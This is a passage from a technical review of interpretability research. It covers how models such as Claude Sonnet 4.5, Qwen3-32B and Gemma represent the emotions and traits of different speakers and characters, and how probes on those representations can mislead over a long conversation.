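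The other comparison is between a user who reports feeling an emotion and one who reports not feeling it. At the emotion word, the two versions have similar scores in early layers, but the score for the negated version drops to near zero by the late layers. At the colon, both the emotional content and the difference between the two versions appear only in the later layers.

These results suggest that early layers mostly encode the emotion a word or phrase conveys by itself, while later ones encode the emotion relevant to what comes next. The emotions' arrangement relative to each other (joy close to excitement, far from sadness) stays fairly stable from the early-middle layers on, but which emotion is active at a given token changes with depth. Comparing the user's and the Assistant's turns in an early layer would therefore mainly show differences in vocabulary. This is a good reason for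 the team's usual choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

The party example also suggests that we shouldn't take "local" too literally. The late layers still represent the couple's difficulties after a dozen or more cheerful words, so the representation of an emotion can outlast the phrase that introduced it. But the example doesn't show an emotion staying active when it is irrelevant to the current text.

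### What lasts from one turn to the next

Human emotions usually persist. Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of a person who has received devastating news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a participant's emotion in its activations in the same way, a suitable probe should find it at every token of that participant's turns, even during small talk or a piece of fiction.

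To look for one, the team generated dialogues in which a preamble describes a character's emotional state, and varied how the state relates to what the character goes on to say. They pooled the dialogues, extracted activations from that character's turns, and trained a logistic regression classifier to choose among 15 emotions. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On the tenth of the data that they had held out, the classifier did much better than that in all five conditions:

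| Relation between the emotion and the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses it naturally | 0.713 |
| The character hides it | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, in talk about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, while the character writes a story | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, while the character discusses other people | 0.826 |

At first sight this looks like a persistent state. The neutral-topic condition is the most relevant because its words have the least to do with the emotion, and its result of 0.386 is almost six times chance.

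Sofroniew and colleagues nevertheless distrusted the result. When they ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents instead of generated dialogues, the scores were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The story vectors had passed the equivalent check. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

Another reason for caution is that the preamble describes the emotion. If it was still in the model's context, attention could have carried traces of that description to every later token. A classifier could detect those traces even if the model maintained nothing like a mood. An angry character who writes a story may also write an angrier one, in which case the emotion isn't absent from the text. These explanations are hard to dismiss because accuracy was high for story writing and for discussing others,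 and higher for both than for natural expression.

The failure to find a convincing probe doesn't prove that no persistent state exists. If there is one, the team expects that the model represents it nonlinearly, or leaves it implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can recall it. The team's 16 scenarios about two people with different emotions give some direct support to the second possibility. At the emotion words themselves, the matching vectors are active from the early layers on, but at a word such as "her", the right person's emotion reappears in the later layers. We should see this delay if the model has to identify the person and fetch the emotion from the earlier sentence.

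The scenarios name the emotions, so this is an easy case of recall. The model may retrieve a mood differently when it has to infer it from a person's tone. Still, the result shows how an Assistant could seem to stay in one mood for an entire conversation without any lasting activity, by recomputing or retrieving the same emotion each time it becomes relevant.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examined this division between storing and fetching in task-oriented dialogue, with far more data, though for facts instead of emotions. Dokme and Heck tested eight models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2), with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The dialogues come from MultiWOZ and SGD, two collections in which users look for restaurants, hotels and other services. The model has to turn the conversation into a database query, with fields such as food type and price range.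 Dokme and Heck fitted linear probes at the place where the user mentioned a value and at the last token before the model writes its query.

At that last token, the probes detected fairly well which fields the user had specified. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections, with 1 being perfect, were between 0.75 and 0.81 across the eight models. On 3,255 instances in which the user had mentioned a field's value exactly three turns earlier, probes identified the value with 96 to 99% accuracy at the mention but only 18 to 31% just before the query.

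High accuracy at the mention is unsurprising, because the word itself is there. Supplying the name of the field, so that only the value remained to be written, raised accuracy on the same instances to between 62 and 94%. The improvement was concentrated in fields with a few possible values. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy for names, times and booking counts was still only 3 to 36%. For many fields, then, the model seems to make a value readable at about the point where it has to write it, and a probe a few tokens earlier would have suggested that the information was gone.

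Blocking later tokens from attending to the original mention reduced the models' accuracy in choosing the correct value from 47–61% to 20–24%, confirming that they rely on that mention. Blocking other spans of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Blocking the original mention hardly changed the probe results for which fields were active, so the models apparently carry forward an outline of the request and look back at the user's text for most of the details.

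If moods work the same way, the reply's activations might encode that the user has a complaint, while the specific kind of annoyance is encoded only at the words that expressed it. But the analogy may not hold, because a mood has a few broad dimensions and affects every sentence of a reply, whereas a restaurant's name matters in one place. Encoding the mood throughout the reply would therefore be more useful.

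Storing a value where it is mentioned has a drawback because nothing erases the value when it becomes outdated. In 304 SGD cases where the user changed their mind, probes could recover the old value at its mention 87 to 90% of the time and the new value at its own mention 89 to 94% of the time, with chance at 50%. A probe just before the model's response identified which value now applied only 48 to 58% of the time, near chance. In a related test with constructed dialogues, however, the three strongest models chose the valid value on 76 to 82% of the items that the probe got wrong.

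Even so, the replaced value still had some influence. Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues in which the same value appears at the same position and only a final cue determines whether it still holds. Masking the mention lowered the value's log-probability relative to its competitor by an average of 14.7 when the value still held and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. In a separate test on updates, all eight models initially depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference.

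If a user arrives furious and later calms down, the conversation contains both states. A model that separates its own state from the user's only by processing stage, and recalls the user's state by attention, has to select the user's current mood each time it needs it and may sometimes retrieve the wrong one. A persistent, regularly updated direction for the user's state would avoid this problem, but nobody has yet found one for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

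### When the same direction gives the opposite reading

All of these tests assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested that assumption for factuality, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that each answer was correct equally often, and appended each question to a conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer token to separate true answers from false ones. Their summary measure is

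$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^+$ the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ the false one. The margin is positive when true answers score higher and negative when the order is reversed.

As a warm-up, they fitted the classifier without any preceding conversation, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of inverted answers. The classifier's margin on new questions turned negative. A toy example shows how this can happen. Let $v$ be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let $r$ be +1 in normal conversation and −1 on opposite day, and suppose the model encodes $r\,v$ along some direction. The product is positive whenever the answer fits what the model is supposed to say. Since $r\,v$ equals $v$ when $r=+1$, a researcher who fits the classifier only on normal conversation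 can't tell the two apart, and will call the direction "factuality" until they test it where $r=-1$.

To rule out this explanation, Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the training data for all later probes. The better probes still reversed in longer conversations, including a published dialogue in which a model discusses its own consciousness and a role play in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly stable to the end on general science questions.

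The model's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% with no conversation to 95% after either dialogue, but it fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. The correct answer to some of the consciousness questions is debatable, which is partly why the researchers added the chakra dialogue. The results were similar whether Gemma had generated the consciousness conversation or the researchers had pasted in one from elsewhere. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any.

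The experiment most relevant to the question of two participants is a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model dispute whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the answers that scored as factual along the same direction alternated with the side the model was playing. We would expect this if the model had one direction for "true according to the character I am playing" and applied it to each character in turn. Similarly, one set of emotion vectors represents the user's excitement in the message and the Assistant's calm in the reply.

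However, the researchers always presented their test questions as user messages and the answers as replies, so the chat template's marker was the same at every measurement, while the role established by the preceding conversation changed. For beliefs, at least, knowing that a token belongs to the Assistant's turn isn't enough to interpret a reading.

Explicit fiction had much less effect. After the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request, the scores for later questions on the subject changed very little. A story about a model that becomes conscious moved the scores somewhat more, but far less than the dialogue on consciousness did. In both cases the model had told a story as the Assistant and returned to the Assistant role before the questions were asked. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play over a change in the model's underlying beliefs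 as the explanation, but they tested only a few conversations and did not establish the mechanism.

Given these findings, it is risky to fit a probe at the start of a conversation and assume it stays accurate throughout. Retesting it later on neutral material would not have revealed the problem here, because the margin held on general questions but reversed on the relevant ones. Similarly, confirming in the tenth turn that an emotion probe still recognises anger in an unrelated sentence would not show that it correctly reads the quarrel the conversation is about. To check that, a researcher would need test cases about the quarrel itself, with known correct readings.

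Averaging over a conversation can also hide a state that the model encodes. If a direction gives +1 for that state in the first half and −1 in the second, the average is zero. Probes that pool tokens from many turns, as the dialogue probes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 do, would obscure this change. Fitting separate probes to early and late turns would reveal it.

Interventions can fail in the same way. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer. Adding it with no preceding conversation made Gemma more likely to answer "yes", but adding it after the chakra conversation made Gemma more likely to answer "no". It worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so a successful check in one long conversation didn't guarantee the same effect in another. Nobody has reported such a reversal for the emotion vectors, but most of the tests that established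 what those vectors represent used only a single user message and the beginning of a reply.

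## Two sets of directions on the same token

If the model separated the two speakers' states only by processing stage, a probe could not read the user's anger from the Assistant's calm reply, except perhaps at the few tokens where the model retrieves it. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such signals in dialogues where they had set both speakers' emotions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a second, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's.

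### Four probes for each emotion

Claude wrote the dialogues on the same 100 topics as the stories. In each dialogue, a person and an AI assistant talk for six to ten exchanges. The researchers assigned each speaker an emotion, such as excitement for the person and melancholy for the assistant, and prompted Claude to convey both through word choice and tone without naming them. Afterwards, they relabelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant".

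From these dialogues they made the four kinds of probe described earlier for each of the 171 emotions. The cosines show a clear pattern:

- The vector for the Assistant's emotion on Assistant tokens is highly similar to the one for the human's emotion on human tokens.
- The two vectors for the silent participant's emotion are also highly similar to each other.
- On the same tokens, the speaker's vector and the silent participant's vector are nearly orthogonal.

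The paper presents these cosines as charts, but its appendix gives some exact values. For six emotions, it lists the present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker vector. The top three for each are:

| Other speaker's emotion | Closest present-speaker emotions, with cosines |
|---|---|
| Angry | sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332 |
| Afraid | valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251, vigilant 0.219 |
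| Nervous | impatient 0.331, grumpy 0.315, irritated 0.301 |
| Proud | amazed 0.293, surprised 0.293, thankful 0.271 |
| Loving | grief-stricken 0.297, heartbroken 0.261, overwhelmed 0.230 |
| Happy | astonished 0.304, disgusted 0.291, horrified 0.270 |

The full list has six neighbours per emotion. Only "afraid" appears among its own neighbours, in last place, with a cosine of 0.205. For each of the other five emotions, the cosine between its two vectors must be lower than the sixth value on its list, which is 0.298 for anger and between 0.205 and 0.257 for the rest. So the vector for "the other speaker is angry" is closer to the vector for "I am sorry" than to the one for "I am angry".

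The story vectors supplied most of the evidence for separation by stage, so it matters how closely they match the present-speaker vectors. On 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, the two kinds of probe agreed well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.66 across emotions, but they agreed much less on "calm" and "loving". This is a problem because the clearest signs of a change between the user's message and the reply were a rise in "loving" at the colon and a "calm" vector that became active only for the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that people may express these emotions differently in dialogue than in stories.

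### The other speaker's emotion, or a reaction to it

Several of the neighbours in the table look like responses. Someone facing an angry person may well feel sorry, and someone facing a frightened person may become protective. This could be because the model encodes a likely reaction together with the other speaker's emotion, or because the dialogues contained such reactions and the averaging picked them up.

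Random assignment is there to prevent the second. Let $p_k$ be the present-speaker direction for emotion $k$ and $q_j$ the other-speaker direction for emotion $j$. Suppose we average the activations on Assistant tokens over all dialogues in which the human feels $j$, and subtract the overall average. The result is

$$w_j = q_j + \sum_k \left[P(k \mid j) - P(k)\right] p_k.$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of all dialogues in which the Assistant feels $k$, and $P(k \mid j)$ is the same share among dialogues in which the human feels $j$. In ordinary chat logs, angry users mostly get apologetic answers, so the sum would contain a large apologetic component. If emotions are assigned at random, $P(k \mid j)$ equals $P(k)$ and the sum is zero.

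Without random assignment, a model that separates its own state from the user's only by processing stage could produce the whole pattern of cosines. Such a model has no $q_j$, so $w_j$ would consist only of the reaction. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" would point towards "sorry", which could easily be almost orthogonal to "angry". If humans and Assistants react to anger in similar ways, the vectors from their respective tokens would also point in similar directions.

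The dialogues may still favour natural pairs of emotions despite the random assignment. Even a slight tendency matters if $q_j$ is zero or very small, because cosine similarity ignores length and is the same for a faint trace of "sorry" as for a strong one.

The table gives some evidence that the other-speaker vectors contain more than reactions. If the "angry" vector were just a reaction of the "sorry" type, we would expect its cosine with "sorry" to be far above 0.355. The square of that cosine is 0.126, so only about 13% of the vector's squared length lies along "sorry". We can't add the shares for "guilty" and "docile", because these vectors overlap with "sorry" and with each other. A mixture of many different reactions could have a low cosine with each of them, so the low cosines don't rule out that the vector consists only of reactions.

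A more direct check would remove from the other-speaker vectors everything that a combination of present-speaker vectors can reproduce, and see what remains. The team did a similar calculation for vectors made from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion. Removing the space of the story vectors left about 80% of their length. They don't report this calculation for the other-speaker vectors.

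Sofroniew and colleagues tested for reactions across all 171 emotions. For each other-speaker vector, they averaged the arousal (intensity) of the present-speaker emotions, giving more weight to those with more similar vectors. This average had a correlation of −0.47 with the arousal of the other speaker's emotion, so more intense emotions in the other speaker tend to go with calmer ones in the present speaker. For valence (how pleasant an emotion is), the correlation was only 0.07. They speculate that the model regulates arousal in conversation, but acknowledge that biases in the dialogues could produce the same geometry. They add that Claude wrote the dialogues, so such biases may still reflect how Claude expects people to react.

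Some of the neighbours are hard to explain as reactions, since few people respond to a happy person with disgust or horror. The team chose these six emotions because they gave clear results in steering tests. In those tests, adding the other-speaker "angry" vector to the model's activations after a plain greeting made the Assistant apologise, which suggests that the vector does affect replies as a reaction would.

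If the other-speaker directions contain both the other person's emotion and a response to it, they don't correspond exactly to $q$ in the speaker-relative formula. A high score for "the user is angry" could then partly reflect an apology the Assistant is about to make for another reason.

### Slots in a list of characters

Bogdan and Lindsey found a similar division in Qwen3-32B using character traits instead of emotions. They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story, each in four sentences that imply one of 15 traits. George, for example, watches raindrops run down windowpanes and carries smooth stones in his pockets, so he is presumably "calm".

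At the end of each sentence, a probe had to predict the traits of all characters introduced so far. During Mark's description, it should answer "honest" for Mark and still answer "calm" for George. The probe consists of several classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides which slots to use:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big).$$

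The vector $h_t$ is the residual stream at full stop $t$. Each of the $K$ slots has a matrix $W_k$, shared by all characters, which converts that vector into 15 scores $z_{k,t}$, one per trait. The router matrix $R_e$ for the $e$-th character converts the same vector into $K$ weights $\alpha_{e,t}$ that add up to 1. The probe takes the weighted sum of the slots' scores, and the final softmax turns it into a probability for each trait.

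Training adjusts the slots and routers together to make the predictions more accurate, without specifying what any slot is for. The routers still came to use one slot for the character being described and another for the character described just before. At the full stops in Mark's description, Mark's router selects the current-character slot and George's selects the previous-character slot. George's router had selected the current-character slot during George's own description.

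Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes with different numbers of slots and tested them on held-out prompts. Random guessing among 15 traits would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

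The jump from one slot to two is about as large as it could be if the second slot did nothing but read the previous character. Each prompt requires 144 predictions, of which 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. With one slot, the probe has to give the same answer for every character at a given full stop. If it always named the current character's trait and matched the others only by luck, it would score

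$$\frac{32}{144} + \frac{112}{144}\cdot\frac{1}{15} \approx 27.4\%,$$

assuming that traits are assigned independently. Perfect answers for the previous character as well would raise this to 45.6%. Qwen3-32B's scores are slightly higher in both cases, presumably because the probe also picks up a little about other characters.

A second slot can help this much only if the previous character's trait can be read separately from the current one's. If both lay along the same directions at Mark's full stops, the probe might detect "honest" and "calm" but couldn't match each trait to its character. Further slots mostly help with characters further back. Even if every answer about the current and previous characters were right, Qwen3-32B's score of 56.3% with four slots would imply an average accuracy of at least 25% on the earlier characters. The first character's trait remains easy to read until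 late in the list, while the others quickly become harder to read.

Sharing slots between characters could create a false pattern, so the researchers also trained a separate classifier for every combination of character and full stop. Their accuracy was lower, at 50.3%, probably because each classifier had less data, but the pattern was the same.

The weights of the current and previous slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single token carries the same kind of information about two people along largely different directions. In the dialogues, the two people are the speakers, while in the lists, a single user describes them both. But because the speakers in a dialogue take turns, "the other speaker" is always also "the speaker of the previous turn". The two studies may therefore have found the same mechanism, one that separates the latest speaker or character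 from the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey found the same two slots when the user and the Assistant took turns describing characters.

### How much a low cosine proves

The cosine of two random directions in a high-dimensional space is usually close to zero. If $u$ is a fixed vector and $v$ a random one, both of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the average square of the first is $1/d$, and the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

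*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) uses 4,608-dimensional emotion vectors from Google's Gemma 2 27B. In that many dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is 0.015, and 95% of such cosines fall between −0.03 and 0.03. The best match to a given direction among 171 random ones would reach only about 0.04.

Vectors fitted to noise would also look "nearly orthogonal" to the present-speaker vectors, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the agreement between the two other-speaker vectors rules out noise as the explanation.

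Bogdan and Lindsey call the slots' weights uncorrelated, but by the same baseline, 0.11 would be about seven times the typical chance value in a space of several thousand dimensions. The slots probably overlap slightly.

However, the baseline assumes that random directions are equally likely to point anywhere, and vectors taken from a model don't behave like that. If a fraction $f_i$ of a set's variance lies along its $i$-th principal component (the directions along which the vectors differ most, in order), the typical cosine between two of its vectors is roughly

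$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i f_i^2},$$

provided their lengths are similar. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's story vectors, the first two components account for 26% and 15% of the variance, which is already enough to make the typical cosine about 0.3. Two arbitrary emotions within one set are thus as similar, or as opposed, as an other-speaker vector and its *nearest* present-speaker neighbours. If both sets occupied the same few dimensions, many of those nearest neighbours should have been much closer. This is better evidence for separate subspaces than a comparison with random directions in thousands of dimensions.

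Noise in the estimates can also make a cosine too low. Suppose each measured vector is the true one plus random error. In a large space, the error is nearly orthogonal to everything else, so it makes the vector longer without adding to its dot product with another vector. This gives the correction that psychologists use for unreliable tests:

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \cdot \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

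The reliability $R$ of a vector is the cosine we would expect between two independent estimates of it, each from as much data as the original. To estimate $R$, a researcher can split the data in half, compute the vector from each half and take the cosine $r$ between the two. The full estimate uses twice as much data as each half, so it is more reliable, with $R = 2r/(1+r)$. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.6 means a reliability of 0.75.

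Neither study reports split-half values, so we can only calculate what different reliabilities would imply. The table includes the correlation of 0.34 between the slots' internal structures, which the next part of this section discusses. For that correlation, $R$ is the reliability of the pattern of similarities.

| Measured value | If $R = 0.9$ | If $R = 0.7$ | If $R = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (weights of the two slots) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
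| 0.205 ("afraid", present and other speaker) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.34 (internal structure of the two slots) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

If the two sets of weights were identical and differed only through noise, their reliability would have to be as low as 0.11. That is hard to believe for classifiers that were trained on 8,000 prompts and read the current character's trait almost perfectly. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) gives a rough guide to what similarity is achievable. It compared emotion directions from synthetic sentences with directions from tweets, headlines, plays and other human writing. Across versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the average cosine for the same emotion was between 0.83 and 0.94, even though the texts differed in source and language.

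The four-probe design also limits how much noise could have distorted the results in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cosine between two noisy vectors can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$. So if the two present-speaker vectors have a cosine of, say, 0.8, and the two other-speaker vectors do too, the geometric mean of the four reliabilities must be about 0.8 or more. Noise would then have lowered the cosines between present-speaker and other-speaker vectors by no more than about a fifth on average, for example from 0.25 to 0.20, which is too little to turn a high cosine into a low one. This covers only random error, since a quirk shared by all the dialogues would make the vectors look more reliable than they are.

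The slots need a further caution, because their weights are trained to *read* a trait, and the best direction for reading something isn't always the direction along which the model writes it. Suppose a model writes the current and previous character's state along $p$ and $q$, which have a cosine of $c$. To read the current state without interference from the previous one, a classifier has to use $p - cq$, which is orthogonal to $q$. To read the previous state, it has to use $q - cp$. The cosine between these two readers is

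$$\frac{(p-cq)\cdot(q-cp)}{1-c^2} = \frac{-c + c^3}{1-c^2} = -c.$$

With noisy activations, the best reader is a compromise between $p$ and $p - cq$, and the cosine between the readers falls between $c$ and $-c$. It can be close to zero even when $p$ and $q overlap considerably. A correlation of 0.11 between the weights therefore shows that the two traits can be read separately, but it doesn't show the angle between the directions the model uses to store them. Vectors made by subtracting averages don't have this problem as long as the states are independent. Bogdan and Lindsey computed such averages for their steering experiments, so comparing those would be straightforward.

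### Do the two sets have the same internal structure?

The studies disagree about how the two sets of directions are organised. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors within each set and found that the two resulting tables were highly consistent. If anger is close to fury and far from joy among the present-speaker vectors, the same holds among the other-speaker vectors. One set could be a rotated copy of the other, because a rotation changes where vectors point but preserves the angles between them.

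Bogdan and Lindsey made the same kind of comparison for the weights of their two slots and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the tables. They conclude that the previous-character slot isn't simply a rotation of the current-character slot.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of concepts. The 171 emotions include many near-synonyms, such as "scared", "frightened" and "terrified". Almost any method will place these close together, which raises the correlation. Bogdan and Lindsey chose their 15 traits to be distinct in meaning, so there are fewer large similarities that could appear in both slots. The traits also give only 105 pairs to compare, while the emotions give 14,535. Treating the trait pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.50 for the correlation, but the true uncertainty is larger because each trait occurs in 14 pairs.

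Hollowell gives an example of how much the number of concepts matters. With all 171 emotions, the second principal component in Gemma correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of arousal. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation was 0.43, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. Sofroniew and colleagues could repeat their comparison with random sets of 15 dissimilar emotions to see whether this explains the disagreement.

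The methods also differ. Classifiers emphasise whatever distinguishes one trait from the others, so two similar traits can get quite different weights, while averages keep what similar emotions have in common. Hollowell cites a 2026 study by Jeong in which implementation choices alone reduced the correlations between two analyses of emotion vectors to 0.02–0.03.

High agreement between the sets of emotion vectors may also be less informative than it seems. Hollowell found that in Gemma, much of the emotions' arrangement, including their families and nearest neighbours, already exists in the static word vectors that enter the first layer. If attention carries only the general tone of the other speaker's words into the current turn, the other-speaker vectors could get this arrangement from the word vectors even if the model doesn't represent that person's state in any detail.

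Both results could also be right. An attention head copies information through a matrix that passes on only some of it. If the copy of a character's trait kept only how sociable the person is, "nurturing" and "social" would look more alike in the previous-character slot than in the current one, and "patient" and "practical" might become hard to tell apart. The model may need a more faithful copy of emotions, because a good reply to an angry person differs from a good reply to a sad one. The results would then differ because of the kind of information or because of the model, and we can't tell which because the existing experiments change both at once.

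### Replications in open models

Outsiders can inspect the activations of Qwen3-32B but not those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since April 2026, several groups have looked for the same emotion vectors in open models, but the studies described here repeated only the analysis of single emotions, not the comparison between speakers.

Hollowell's replication is the closest to the original. It follows the published procedure on a Gemma model without chat training, using the same number of newly generated stories (205,200). The first two principal components account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to the values for Claude. The first correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The relation to arousal appeared only with the full set of emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

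*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the valence component in two small models, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories, and the researchers tested both models on both sets to separate each model's geometry from the peculiarities of its training texts.

These results make it likely that present-speaker emotion vectors exist in many models, since the story vectors are closely related to them. They don't show whether the other models have a second set for the silent participant, because Hollowell left out the analyses that involve an Assistant. When Hollowell tried to read emotions from user messages in Gemma, the highest-scoring emotion was wrong for all 12 test prompts because some vectors gave high scores to almost everything. Hollowell then subtracted each vector's average score, which put the intended emotion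 in the top 15 of 171 for every prompt, but decided to do this only after the first test had failed. Anyone replicating the four-probe experiment would need to choose the scoring rule in advance.

The best evidence so far from open models that one token can hold two people's states comes from the character lists. All three models in the table above gained 15 to 18 percentage points from a second slot, including Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the larger Qwen's parameters. But the lists cover only lasting traits of fictional people. In a September 2026 review of the follow-up work, Hollowell found no comparable result for the emotions of a user and an Assistant in an open model, but may have missed one.

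## Whether the directions belong to the Assistant or to whoever is speaking

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vector for an angry Assistant on the Assistant's turn closely resembles the vector for an angry human on the human's turn. This is consistent with directions defined relative to whoever is speaking. But the model might use its two sets of directions only in chats between a user and an Assistant, or it might have an additional representation of the Assistant's state that these comparisons don't detect. Experiments with other speakers make the first possibility unlikely, but the second is much harder to rule out.

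### The same dialogues under other names

Sofroniew and colleagues relabelled the speakers in their dialogues "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got the same two clusters of vectors as before, one for the present speaker and one for the other speaker. They got this result both from bare transcripts and from dialogues that the Assistant tells as a story. They also presented the third-person stories behind the original emotion vectors as stories told by the Assistant, and the resulting vectors closely matched the originals.

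A bare transcript has no label marking one speaker as the character the model usually plays. If the emotion directions depended on that character, removing the label should have changed them. But the lines still come from an AI assistant talking to a human, and the model may recognise the role from what the AI says. The third-person stories weaken this objection, because their characters are mostly ordinary people and their vectors still resemble the present-speaker ones.

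The team calls the two clusters "self" and "other". "Self" here means whoever is speaking, so an angry user counts as "self" while complaining.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that they saw no significant Human-specific or Assistant-specific representations in these probes. We can work out how large a difference such a comparison could miss. Let the human's vector for an emotion be $p$, with length 1, and the Assistant's be $p+m$, where $m$ is an extra part that only the Assistant has and that is orthogonal to $p$. Then

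$$\cos(p,\,p+m) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert m\rVert^2}}.$$

At a cosine of 0.9, which most people would call high, $m$ could be almost half as long as $p$ (0.48), and at 0.95 it could be a third as long. Noise in the estimates also lowers the cosine, so the true $m$ would probably be shorter. A high cosine therefore rules out the possibility that the Assistant's emotions lie mostly along their own directions, but it is compatible with a modest addition to the shared ones.

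### When user and Assistant take turns

Bogdan and Lindsey studied the two roles in Qwen3-32B using a game. The user proposes that they take turns describing either a hypothetical character or themselves, and starts with Victoria, who goes over conversations for hours after they end. The Assistant describes Ryan, who wakes at dawn without an alarm, then the user describes Alice, and they continue until there are eight characters. Bogdan and Lindsey drew the descriptions from the same pool they used for the lists where the user described everyone, and they trained the same kind of probe, this time with five slots.

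The probe was about as accurate as it had been on the lists, reaching 29.2% with one slot, 46.9% with two and 56.8% with five. Again, one slot read the current character's trait and another read the previous character's.

The probe could easily have found slots tied to roles if the model used them. Each character has its own router, and the user always describes the first, third, fifth and seventh characters. Ryan's router could therefore have selected an "Assistant slot" at every full stop, and Victoria's a "user slot". Instead, the slot for Ryan's trait changed as the conversation went on:

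| Turn | Speaker | Slot that reads Ryan's trait | If slots belonged to roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Assistant | Current character | Assistant slot |
| 3 | User | Previous character | Assistant slot |
| 4 | Assistant | Earlier character from the same role | Assistant slot |
| 5 | User | Probably a mixed slot for older characters | Assistant slot |
| 6 | Assistant | Earlier character from the same role | Assistant slot |

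The new same-role slot reads Ryan's trait on the Assistant's later turns and Alice's on the user's later turns. Qwen3-32B therefore encodes who introduced a character, but relative to the current speaker. Bogdan and Lindsey say the slots work "relativistically".

Because the speakers strictly alternate, turns with the same role are always an even number of turns apart. Distance alone probably doesn't explain the same-role slot, since the lists contained the same distances and showed no clear specialisation of this kind. But the slot is still less dependable than those for the current and previous characters, which appeared in every setup and model. The small Qwen3-0.6B had only those two. Qwen and Llama models organised older characters differently, and the neat structure broke down when one turn described several characters.

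Bogdan and Lindsey found one difference between the roles. A character described by the user remained somewhat easier to read on the next turn than one described by the Assistant. Alice's trait also persisted further into the conversation than those of the characters just before and after her, both of whom the Assistant had described, so her position in the sequence doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that post-training may have taught the model that a reply should depend more on the user's last message than the reverse. The effect is modest, and both roles use the same slots, differing only in how strongly the model represents the information. It also doesn't support the idea of a special place for the Assistant, because the information that lasts longer comes from the user.

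### When each describes itself

The game shows how Qwen3-32B organises information by who supplied it, but that information is about Ryan, not the Assistant. In a variation that comes closer to the Assistant's own state, the researchers replaced the second description with the Assistant's description of itself and the third with the user's description of themselves. They kept the texts but put them in the first person, so the Assistant now claims to wake at dawn.

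This made no detectable difference. The same slots read the self-described traits at the same positions, with about the same accuracy. Bogdan and Lindsey also saw no special treatment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, but they don't show those results.

It is doubtful whether Qwen3-32B took these passages as descriptions of itself. They mention getting up in the morning, which a language model doesn't do, and the game was about hypothetical characters, so the model may have treated "Me" as another made-up person. The researchers also wrote the Assistant's lines in advance, so the model did not generate these descriptions itself.

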